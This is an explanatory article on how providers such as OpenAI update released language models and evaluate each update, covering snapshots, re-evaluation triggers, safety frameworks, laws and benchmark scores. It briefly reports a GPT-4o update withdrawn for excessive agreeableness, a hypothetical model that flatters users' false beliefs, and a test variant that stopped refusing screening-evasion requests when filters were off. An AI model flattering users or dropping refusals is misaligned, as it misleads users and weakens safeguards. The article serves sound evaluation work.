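# Updating language models after release and evaluating the safety of each update

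## What changes in a language model after its release

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model that a company has trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. The company usually keeps changing the model while people use it, and any change can make the answers more or less safe or accurate. Evaluating an update means checking for these effects, if possible before everyone receives it.

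When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it promised on the product page to keep improving the model "at a regular cadence as more people use it" (OpenAI, 2023). On the same page, it reported that in internal tests GPT-4 was 82% less likely than an earlier model, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for content that OpenAI's rules forbid, and 40% more likely to produce factual responses.

Those results describe one version of GPT-4, the one OpenAI had after six months of safety work. The promise means there will be other versions, but nothing on the page commits OpenAI to repeating the tests on them. Both results are also ratios, so a later evaluator has no fixed level to compare a new version with. A fall of 82% could be from 10 bad answers in 100 to 1.8, or from 1 in 100 to 0.18. The factuality figure does imply that GPT-3.5 scored about 71% or less on that test, because no model can be factual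 more than 100% of the time.

### What a provider can change

An update here means any change to a released model, or to the system around it, that can alter its answers. Most of the examples below come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a public log with dated entries.

The most fundamental change is to the weights, the billions of numbers that determine which words the model produces. Providers change them after release mainly through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the provider collects examples of good answers and adjusts the weights to make similar answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring system grades them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In October 2025, for instance, OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant, then the fast model in ChatGPT, to recognise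 signs of emotional distress more accurately.

All of a model's behaviours depend on the same weights, so training that targets one of them can change others. A behaviour that gets worse in the new version is called a regression, and the provider may not know in advance where to look for it. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it told users that people tended to prefer the new version, but that it could not describe exactly how the answers differed. It called measuring such differences an area of research in itself.

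Other updates don't change the weights. The provider can rewrite the system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation, without any training. OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational this way in January 2026. Providers can also change how long a reasoning model may work through a problem before it answers. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time for the two faster settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking. It also shortened the time for the "Extended" setting by mistake, and restored it on February 4.

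Filters are separate programs that screen requests or answers and can block them. A stricter filter lowers the number of harmful answers that reach users, even if the model is just as likely to write them as before. Tools let the model do things beyond writing text, such as searching the web or reading a file. When a model searches the web, its accuracy depends partly on the pages it finds.

Routing is the choice of which model handles a request. Someone using a single product may get answers from several models. From March 2026, for example, OpenAI switched paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. It made a larger change in December 2025, according to a copy of its release note on the site Devicebase. ChatGPT had been automatically sending some questions from free users to a reasoning model. OpenAI ended that and made GPT-5.2 Instant the default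 for those users. Since GPT-5.2 itself was new that day, anyone comparing free ChatGPT before and after would have seen the combined effect of two updates, and could not have separated them from outside.

### Snapshots and aliases

Developers who build their own products on a model reach it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. They can usually request either a snapshot, a dated version of the model that doesn't change, or an alias, a name that the provider can point to a newer version at any time. In March 2025 OpenAI pointed the alias "chatgpt-4o-latest" to a new version of GPT-4o and planned to release a dated version some weeks later. Until then, developers who wanted a fixed version had to use an older model.

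The practice continued in 2026. According to Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT's default Instant model with better accuracy and personalization*, developers could use GPT-5.5 Instant in May under the name "chat-latest". OpenAI updated that model on May 28, both for developers and in ChatGPT. A program that called "chat-latest" in early May and again in June could have used two different versions without any change to its code. This kind of change over time in a service that keeps its name is called drift, whatever its cause.

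People who use ChatGPT see only a model's name, which may refer to more than one model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* gives July 9, 2026 as the date GPT-5.6 Sol arrived in ChatGPT. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) introduced a version tuned for everyday conversation, available only in Chat. The version in the company's work and coding tools stayed the same, and both were called "GPT-5.6 Sol". A test result for GPT-5.6 Sol from that August is of little use unless the tester also recorded the product and the date. Even when a tester uses a snapshot, which fixes the model, the provider can still change the filters around it.

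### Why launch results go out of date

Test results for a language model can go out of date because the model changes. Researchers who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 found large differences on some tasks. A newer model can also do worse than the one it replaces. News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026) pointed to regressions on some tests of safety for teenagers in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6, the report in which a developer publishes its safety tests. Sometimes a result is out of date before the launch. In November 2026, early testers complained that GPT-6.2 got stuck in loops and stopped tasks too soon. Keverenge's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that some of them had missed last-minute improvements. If so, those testers reviewed a version that was never released to the public.

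Even if the weights, prompts and filters stayed the same, the users and their requests would still change. GPT-4 had relatively few users at first. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI releases GPT-4* (2023) describes a usage cap for paying subscribers and a waiting list for developers. In November 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users. By May 2026 it had more than 900 million, according to heise online's *OpenAI improves the ChatGPT that almost everyone uses*, and in August OpenAI reported 1 billion. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* also reports 2.5 million businesses.

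A rare fault can occur often when a model has many users. If a billion people each sent one message a week, a fault in one answer per 100,000 would occur 10,000 times a week. The kinds of requests also change. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for September and October 2026 cover explanations of a user's own health records, advice based on linked bank accounts (extended to free users in the United States on October 2) and summaries of uploaded recordings. A set of test prompts from early 2023 would contain few or no such requests.

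The tests, the graders and the standard they apply also change. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, in September, October and December 2025. The September revision replaced the old guidance on refusals with "safe completion", meaning that the model should help as far as it safely can. The same flat refusal might have passed under the earlier text and failed under the later one. The December revision added principles for users under 18, and by August 2026 OpenAI had new evaluations for that age group that had no equivalent in the 2023 launch figures. The grader, the program that marks answers as acceptable or faulty, is often itself a language model. OpenAI was already using GPT-4 in 2023 to refine the classifiers in its evaluations and monitoring. Replacing the grader with a newer model can change the scores even when the model being tested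 has not changed.

So a model's score at launch may differ from a later score because the model, the prompts or the marking changed. Only a test that keeps the prompts and marking fixed can show that the update caused the difference.

### Factuality and bias

Factuality is the extent to which the checkable statements in a model's answers are true. A hallucination is a false statement that the model presents as fact. Errors are commonly counted either per claim or per response, and the two methods give different numbers. Neowin reports that, by OpenAI's per-claim count, GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial questions. Three months later, OpenAI counted per response and found that responses with at least one factual error were 68% less common with the new GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant on prompts in the same three fields.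 Multiplying the two reductions would not give the total gain since GPT-5.3, because one counts claims and the other counts responses.

A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two counts can be. If an answer contains n statements and each is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 20 statements and an error rate of 2% per statement, that is 33%. Cut the answer to 10 statements and leave the error rate alone, and it is 18%. The share of faulty responses has fallen by 45% and the model is no more accurate than before. Real errors tend to cluster, so actual figures would differ, but the direction holds. This matters for the August 2026 result because the same update also made answers more focused and cut unneeded detail. Some of the 68% may be brevity, and the announcement does not separate the two effects. (A user may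 well be better off with fewer errors per answer however they come about. It is still a different achievement from getting more facts right.)

Bias here means a systematic difference in a model's answers that tracks a person's group, such as gender or ethnicity, or that favours one political side, when the request gives no good reason for the difference. A single answer seldom shows bias, so an evaluator has to compare many answers to requests that differ only in the feature in question, such as the same request for career advice under a man's name and under a woman's. In 2023, OpenAI listed social biases and hallucinations among GPT-4's known limitations. It gave no figure for social biases on that page, whereas a ratio was available for factuality.

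### How often ChatGPT's models change

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and updated it repeatedly over the next year under the same name. OpenAI counts five major updates in that year. Its log has six entries announcing changes to the model (August 12, September 3 and November 20, 2024, then January 29, March 27 and April 25, 2025), so presumably one did not qualify as major. OpenAI withdrew the last of the six within four days because it had made the model too agreeable.

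From late 2025 the names themselves changed quickly. These are the main changes to the models that people get in ChatGPT:

- **December 2025.** GPT-5.2 Instant becomes the default for free users.
- **February 13, 2026.** GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT. Developers keep their access to it.
- **March 3.** GPT-5.3 Instant arrives and becomes the default for logged-in users. TechInformed's *OpenAI makes GPT-5.3 the new ChatGPT default* notes that business and university workspaces on the Enterprise and Edu plans do not get it until an administrator turns it on.
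- **May 5.** GPT-5.5 Instant takes over. Paying users can keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).
- **August 6.** Paying users get the conversational version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the same week GPT-5.6 Luna becomes the default for free users.
- **October 7 and 8.** GPT-6 Sol replaces GPT-5.6 for paying users and GPT-6 Luna for free users, in the Chat tab only.
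- **November 23.** A version of GPT-6.2 Sol reaches the Chat tab on paid plans, as Europa Press' *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas* (2026) reported. Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026) gives December 23 as the date on which OpenAI will retire GPT-5.6.

Users notice when a model changes. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, found admirers of the old model calling its replacement inferior. Such complaints are useful evidence of what people like, but a model can become less truthful or less fair without becoming less likeable.

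Free users got four new default models between March and October 2026, on average 73 days apart. The log also records updates that changed the default model without changing its name, on January 22, February 10, March 16 and May 28. The March 16 update came 13 days after the release of the model it changed. OpenAI spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, and no provider can spend that long on each update at this rate.

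## Deciding which updates need a new safety evaluation

A provider that changes its models every few weeks can't repeat every test for each update, so it needs a rule for choosing which updates to test and how thoroughly. It must decide separately whether to publish the results. A company can test an update at length and publish nothing, or announce an update in its release notes after very little testing.

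### Four possible triggers

The first company rules were based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) called for new evaluations whenever "effective compute" had more than doubled. Effective compute also accounts for better algorithms, so tripling both computing power and algorithmic efficiency increases it ninefold. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set the threshold at a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated fine-tuning.

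Compute is easy to measure, but a rule based on compute growth will almost never require a new evaluation for an update to a finished model. Suppose the original training took 100 units of compute and each update adds one. A rule that requires a new evaluation when total compute doubles would first apply after about 100 updates, and a fourfold rule after about 300. Capabilities can also rise without much new training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) attributes the company's faster releases partly to advances in reasoning that had made better models possible with less training than before.

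A second option is to test again when the model becomes more capable. This is a better guide to the risk from dangerous knowledge, but it is circular, because someone has to test the model to find out whether it needs testing. The usual solution is to run quick automated tests first and more thorough ones only if the scores move. The outcome also depends on the baseline. If every update raises a score by 3% and the rule requires a 10% gain over the previous version, no update will ever qualify. If the baseline is instead the last version that had a full evaluation, the fourth update will qualify, since 1.03⁴ is about 1.13. A capability rule also misses faults that aren't abilities, because a model can become less fair, or quicker to agree with a user's mistakes, with no change in its score on a biology test.

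Third, the provider could test after any change to the weights. The provider always knows when it has changed them, so it is clear when the rule applies, and the rule would have covered every retrained version of GPT-4o. It doesn't cover new system prompts, filters, tools or routing. It also would not have required a test when OpenAI mistakenly shortened GPT-5.2 Thinking's thinking times in January 2026.

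The last candidate rule is to evaluate any change that users could notice. This covers changes to prompts and routing, but a provider can't reliably apply the rule before release because it may be unable to describe how the answers differ, as OpenAI was with GPT-4o in August 2024. Individual users also can't notice some faults. People who ask a question because they don't know the answer often won't recognise a false answer, and bias seldom shows in a single conversation.

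For factual error and bias, the safest rule is probably to run a short, fixed set of tests after every change to the weights or the surrounding system, and a longer set when the short one shows a difference or the change is large. The company frameworks have similar rules, but for a much narrower set of risks.

### What the companies have promised

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve companies with published policies for their most advanced systems. The elements these policies share include capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without new protections.

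OpenAI's current framework dates from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it, so readers may want to check for a newer version. The framework applies to a new or updated deployment if it has a "plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" and no existing Safeguards Report addresses its risks. A Safeguards Report sets out the protections for a deployment and the evidence that they work. The thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, with two levels for each area. At "High", a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and at "Critical" it opens a new route.

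OpenAI lists several kinds of change that this covers:

- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company
- agents that substantially extend what AI systems can do, including some that only its own staff use
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply
- incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

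The word "unexpectedly" in the last item means the rule only works if OpenAI runs some capability tests on updates it expects to be minor, because an unexpected result can only be found by testing. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, settles doubtful cases. Covered models go through automated tests, and the group can then ask for slower work such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model.

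Under a footnote, fine-tuned versions of a model that OpenAI has already placed below High ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. This exception would have covered most ChatGPT updates in early 2025, but it no longer applies to the main models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) treats both of that month's new ChatGPT models, including the default for free users, as High for biology and chemistry and for cybersecurity. An update to a High model still doesn't automatically need new safeguards, because the existing ones may already address its risks.

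On publication, OpenAI promises to release results for "major deployments". The framework has no definition of "major".

Anthropic relies more on a regular schedule. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model in public use on a chosen date, which can be no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic says these reports won't accompany each release. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than all those whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. Those already analysed models are the right baseline, since small gains over several releases will eventually add up to a significant difference.

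A calendar rule also catches changes that nobody thought important at the time, but it can miss models that are released and replaced between reporting dates. Free ChatGPT users got a new default model every 73 days in 2026. At that rate, with a report every six months, only two in five default models would be in use on a reporting date. A version as short-lived as the GPT-4o update of April 2025 could be released and withdrawn without appearing in any report.

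Shorter intervals between evaluations can lead to rushed tests, which may make a model appear less capable than it is. Anthropic (2026) reports that it once finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and that the extra days allowed better elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full abilities. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushing the tests.

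Google DeepMind also ties its assessments to capability. Its *Frontier Safety* describes protocols to detect when a model reaches dangerous capability levels "throughout the model lifecycle", including after release. Since April 2026, it has used two kinds of capability level. According to the newsletter summary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a Tracked Capability Level triggers a proportionate assessment once a risk becomes significant, before the model reaches the more serious Critical Capability Level. Google DeepMind (2025) notes that the new levels exist only in certain domains.

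Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's framework requires a new evaluation when a model scores worse on bias, ordinary factual errors or other less severe harms. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's examples of catastrophic risk are existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. Both companies say they deal with lesser harms elsewhere. OpenAI mentions separate research on emotional well-being and preventing bias, and Anthropic points to its usage rules and its research on societal impacts.

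### What the laws add

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law defines frontier models by compute but gives no test for "substantially". A company could judge a modification by its compute, its effect on capability or its effect on behaviour, and reach different answers for the same update.

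Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. Catastrophic risk here means a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is a much lower threshold than in the company frameworks. A rise in biased or false answers would still not normally meet it. Developers must also publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses, but they do not have to publish error rates.

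The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, covers updates in more detail. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company plans to comply with both the code and the California law. OpenAI will revise its Model Report, the document that explains why it considers a model's risks acceptable, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for that judgement has been "materially undermined". The framework gives three examples: further training materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations materially increase the risk, or a serious incident occurs. Under the second, a new tool or product can trigger a revision even if the model's weights stay the same.

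Every six months OpenAI will also decide whether the reports on its most capable models need revising. It won't consider a revision necessary if capabilities haven't materially changed since the last one, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. OpenAI releases models so frequently that the second exception could apply often.

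OpenAI says that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests between full assessments, for instance when it releases an updated model. These tests are similar to the short test set described above, but OpenAI does not commit to running them. They cover the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation such as election interference.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Like the California law it is based on, it is about catastrophic harm.

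### A personality update under each rule

Suppose a company trains its chat model for a few more days on conversations that people rated highly for warmth. The model's scores on biology, cybersecurity and AI research don't change, and neither do its tools and filters. Its answers become friendlier, but it also starts to agree more often with users' false beliefs, and the company doesn't notice.

| Rule | What the company must do |
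|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Nothing, if the existing Safeguards Report still holds |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No separate analysis; include the model in the next Risk Report if it is still in use |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Probably nothing, since the model has reached no new capability level |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a transparency report, but only if the model is "substantially modified" |
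| New York's RAISE Act | No incident report, unless the update causes a critical safety incident |
| EU code of practice | Leave the Model Report as it is, unless the update undermines the case for accepting the risks; the six-month check continues |

The company can't assume that the condition in the first row holds. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a safeguard, and OpenAI lists it among the ways to stop malicious users. A model trained to please people may refuse them less often, which would raise the risk of severe harm even if the model has gained no new knowledge. The company would therefore need to test refusals before concluding that it has no further duties. It would also need to test them under the EU code, because weaker refusals could undermine the reasons for calling a risk acceptable.

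No rule in the table covers a model's tendency to confirm users' mistakes, the fault that most users would encounter. Harmful manipulation is the nearest category, but OpenAI describes it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, as in a propaganda campaign. Testing for excessive agreement is therefore voluntary. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat such faults as reasons to block a launch.

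### What OpenAI publishes about its updates

In practice, OpenAI publishes more than these rules require. On May 14, 2025, less than three weeks after that withdrawal, it opened a web page, the *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), to address the problem of outdated launch figures. OpenAI explained there that system cards describe safety at launch, whereas the hub would let it share results "on an ongoing basis". It promised periodic updates but gave no schedule.

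The hub's four groups of tests measured whether models produced forbidden content, gave in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), made factual errors, and obeyed the right instructions when instructions conflicted. The factual tests used short questions, about four thousand in the larger set, which the models answered without searching the web. The hub had no test of bias. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* pointed out that OpenAI ran the tests and chose which results to show, so nobody could be sure that it would share every problem.

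It is hard to establish whether OpenAI kept the hub up to date. A copy at another web address gives the launch date as its last update, but the original may have been updated after the copy was made. OpenAI's later site, *Deployment safety*, which collects system cards and addenda, is better evidence that the company reports on updates. In autumn 2026 it listed a document on the October update of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and an addendum for a further update to Luna on October 29, three weeks after Luna became the default for free users.

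These documents can cover much more than catastrophic risk. The August 2026 card for GPT-5.6 includes results on self-harm, health advice, factual errors and safety for teenagers, as well as the Preparedness tests. It also labels the models by month, so readers can tell the August versions from the July ones with the same names.

An addendum can be published after the update it covers is already in use. OpenAI deployed its update on emotional distress on October 3, 2025, and published the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) on October 27. For 24 days, people, some of them in distress, used the new version before anyone outside OpenAI could read how it had done in this set of tests. The results were good, with OpenAI reporting 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted, but a late report doesn't help someone decide whether to start using the update. SB 53 was not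 yet in force, but it would now require a transparency report by the day of release if an update like this counted as a substantial modification.

Cards also change after publication. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on September 3, and its change log had six entries by the end of the month. On September 22 OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test because it had set up the earlier run wrongly. The same day it added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a week later it added another on a new product that runs on Astra. A reader who saved the card on the first day would have the wrong health scores and nothing on the two smaller models. Anyone who cites a card should therefore note the date of the version, as they would for the model.

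OpenAI's release notes give dates and short descriptions of model changes, but they mostly don't include test results. To judge how completely OpenAI reports on its updates, an outsider can list every model change in the notes and look for a system card or addendum that covers each one. OpenAI may still have internally tested an update that has neither, but an outsider has no results to check.

### Models without a card of their own

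The best-known dispute about a missing system card began on April 14, 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers without one. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get a separate system card because it was not a frontier model. The next day OpenAI published its current Preparedness Framework, which covers "every frontier model" that the company plans to release. The framework gives o1 and o3 as examples but does not define the term, so OpenAI itself decides which models count as frontier models.

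Critics objected that system cards are one of the few ways for outsiders to learn how a company tested a model. In May, when GPT-4.1 came to ChatGPT, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave a fuller answer. He argued that GPT-4.1 added no new ways of interacting with the model and was no more intelligent than o3, which OpenAI had already evaluated. This is reasonable as an argument about severe risks, because if a stronger model stays below a danger threshold, a weaker one probably does too. It doesn't carry over to everyday faults, because a less intelligent model can easily make more factual errors or treat groups less fairly. OpenAI in effect conceded some of this when it opened the hub on the day GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT. Engadget found results for the model there from the start.

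The 2026 argument about GPT-5.4 Pro was harder to answer that way, because Pro was stronger than GPT-5.4 Thinking. Critics pointed out that OpenAI's card for Thinking didn't cover Pro. Some readers first thought the critics meant that GPT-5.4 had no card at all, so the critics reworded the complaint.

A single card for two closely related models could be roughly accurate about everyday faults, though someone would have to check. For dangerous capabilities, a weaker model's failure to reach a threshold is poor evidence that a stronger one would also fall short. Under OpenAI's own framework, capability tests should use "the highest-capability tier of system settings". Even if Pro were only the Thinking model with more computing time for each answer, the tests on Pro would matter most.

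## Comparing the new version with the old on test prompts

A provider that decides to test an update usually begins with an offline evaluation, a test on a fixed set of prompts with no live users. It keeps everything except the update the same, so that any difference in scores comes either from the update or from chance. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the prompts and sort them into categories before looking at any of the new version's answers. A prompt can be one question or a long conversation that stops at the user's latest message.
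2. Run both versions on every prompt, with the same system prompt, tools and thinking time.
3. Have one grader label all the answers as acceptable or faulty, using the same written instructions for both versions.
4. Compare the versions category by category, looking at which individual answers changed.

Reusing the old version's launch scores in step 2 is safe only if the prompts and the grader have not changed since launch.

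The model settings need as much care as the test prompts. For the August 2026 update described in the card *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest thinking setting it deploys, because most use happens there, and its tests of dangerous capabilities at the highest. It also switched off its filters for the tests of forbidden content, so that the scores would reflect the model's own behaviour.

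Filters can completely hide a regression. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes a case from autumn 2026, when SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, had early access to GPT-6.2 Astra. With the filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, although earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused them. With the filters on, every variant refused throughout, so someone testing only the finished product would have missed the regression. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test even without filters. A full evaluation needs runs both with and without filters, since users get the model and its filters together.

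### Why the prompts are hard

OpenAI used to publish scores on what it called its standard set of forbidden requests. By August 2025, recent models passed almost all of them, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described the set as "relatively saturated". A saturated test can still detect a large drop in performance, but it is poor at detecting small changes, because a model that gets slightly worse will usually fail first on prompts that were already difficult. OpenAI replaced the set with Production Benchmarks, difficult conversations modelled on real ones, which cover several languages and mostly run over many turns.

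Testing with hard prompts also requires far fewer answers. Suppose a fault occurs in one of every 10,000 answers to ordinary prompts, and an update doubles that rate. An evaluator would need about 235,000 such answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the same update raises the fault rate on hard prompts from 10% to 20%, about 200 answers to hard prompts from each version would be enough.

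OpenAI built the test set around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the scores no longer measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI repeatedly notes in its system cards that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. A score of 0.90 means that the model failed on a tenth of these difficult cases. Its failure rate in ordinary conversations on the same subject could be one in a thousand or one in a million.

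This way of choosing prompts also tends to favor the new version. If two equally safe versions each fail on 5% of a large pool of prompts, and only half of their failures overlap, then on a test built from the old version's failures the old version will score 0% and the new one 50%. OpenAI's sets probably draw on several models, so the effect should be weaker there, but it can still hide a regression. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledged the effect for one set of jailbreaks, saying it expected older models to score low because attackers had designed the prompts to defeat them. An evaluator can reduce the bias by including hard prompts chosen without regard to the old version's failures, such as ones that experts wrote from a list of topics.

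### What "not_unsafe" measures

The main score on these benchmarks is called "not_unsafe". For each conversation, a grader checks whether the answer contains anything that OpenAI's policy for that category forbids. The score is the share of answers with no forbidden content, so 1.000 is perfect.

A model that refused every request would score 1.000, so the score has to be read alongside a measure of unnecessary refusals. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI plots that measure against the main score, which it had by then renamed "safe completion rate". The score also counts minor and serious violations equally. When GPT-5's fast model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on sexual exploitation, OpenAI's researchers read the answers and judged the violations to be minor. They may well be right, but readers of the card have to rely on the company's judgment. A false or biased answer can also pass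 if it breaks no rule in the category.

### The October 2025 update

OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant, the one on emotional distress, is a good case to work through because the company published scores for the versions before and after. It ran both through thirteen categories. These are six of them:

| Category | August 15 version | October 3 version | Change in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
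| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 | −90% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 | −95% |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | −47% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | −44% |
| Threatening harassment | 0.653 | 0.706 | −15% |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 | +12% |

The last column compares the shares of faulty answers. On mental health, for instance, the share fell from 72.7% to 7.4%.

Twelve of the thirteen scores rose. If the update had no effect and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, twelve or more would rise about once in 600 attempts. Threatening harassment has little to do with distress, so the training seems to have helped more widely than OpenAI intended.

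The announced reduction of 65–80% is an estimate for real traffic and doesn't come from these scores. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives 65% for severe mental health symptoms, 65% for self-harm and suicide, and about 80% for emotional reliance. In the same post, clinicians who compared answers to difficult conversations found 39–52% fewer undesired answers than with GPT-4o, whereas the other figures use the August version of GPT-5 as the baseline.

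The improvement on mental health is 90% on test prompts and 65% in use. Part of the gap probably comes from choosing test prompts that the old model handled badly. OpenAI also created the mental health and emotional reliance tests for this update, and it used the same written guides to train the model and to track its performance. A model that has learned those guides should do best on a test that follows them closely. The 65% is nearer to what users experienced, but it depends on finding very rare conversations. OpenAI warned that such estimates might change substantially.

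The same caution applies to the level of the scores, since a score of 0.273 doesn't mean that ChatGPT mishandled 73% of conversations with people who were unwell. OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Even if the August version had mishandled 73% of those, it would have failed on roughly seven in every 100,000 messages.

The new version did worse on one test, SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions. The share of false answers rose from 49% to 52%, and accuracy fell from 46% to 44%. If the two runs are treated as separate samples, a three-point rise is about 2.7 standard errors, which would be hard to attribute to chance, though the scores are rounded and the true figure could be anywhere from 1.8 to 3.6. OpenAI printed the results in the addendum without comment. It had reported 47% false answers for the model at its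 launch on August 7, so the rate may have risen five points in two months, to the same 52% that OpenAI gave for GPT-4o. This longer comparison is less secure because the 47% comes from a different card.

### The August 2026 update

Ten months later, OpenAI compared the new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna with the version of GPT-5.5 Instant that they replaced, the June update:

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
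|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.967 | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Extremism | 0.943 | 0.906 | 0.925 |
| Hate | 0.965 | 0.982 | 0.965 |
| Self-harm (standard) | 0.937 | 0.934 | 0.932 |
| Gore | 0.827 | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| Sexual | 0.970 | 0.914 | 0.974 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.939 | 0.922 | 0.966 |

OpenAI called Sol "comparable" to its predecessor except on gore and sexual content, and Luna comparable except on gore. It defined the word as meaning no statistically significant difference. For Sol, both exceptions are declines, of about six points each. OpenAI pointed to an extra filter that keeps graphic erotic content from users, and to further protections for people it believes are under 18. For Luna, the exception is an improvement, from 0.827 to 0.865, which a reader of the text alone could easily take for a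 decline. (Sol also got significantly worse in a different test, simulated long conversations about self-harm.)

Whether a new model looks better or worse can depend on which older version it is compared with. The first version of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.604 on gore, and updates in May and June raised that to 0.827. Sol's score of 0.765 was lower than the June version's, but it would have looked like a clear improvement if OpenAI had compared it with the first version. OpenAI was right to use the June version, since that was the one people were about to lose.

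Comparing a new version only with the one before it can miss a slow decline. On sexual content involving minors, the May update scored 0.991, the June update 0.939 and Sol 0.922. The failure rate rose from under 1% to almost 8% in two steps, and OpenAI reported a significance test only for the second, smaller step. Some of the decline may be noise, but an outsider can't tell how much because the card doesn't give the number of prompts. An evaluator who has the data should also test the new version against the best earlier one.

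### Scores from different cards

OpenAI writes that scores from earlier system cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable", because its policies, graders and datasets change. This makes it hard to look for a trend in the scores published since 2023, though doing so would be useful.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) reports scores of 0.827 on hate and 0.703 on gore for GPT-5.5 Instant. The August card, which lists the same model separately from its May and June updates, reports 1.000 and 0.604. The test had evidently changed, raising one score and lowering the other. Comparing Sol's hate score of 0.982 with the one in the May card would show an improvement of more than 0.15, but within the August card Sol scores slightly lower than GPT-5.5 Instant.

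Categories also change. By May 2026, OpenAI had merged "harassment" into "hate" and renamed "violence" as "gore". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for the October update, still included challenging prompts, but a reader following any one score from 2025 to that autumn has to account for several such changes.

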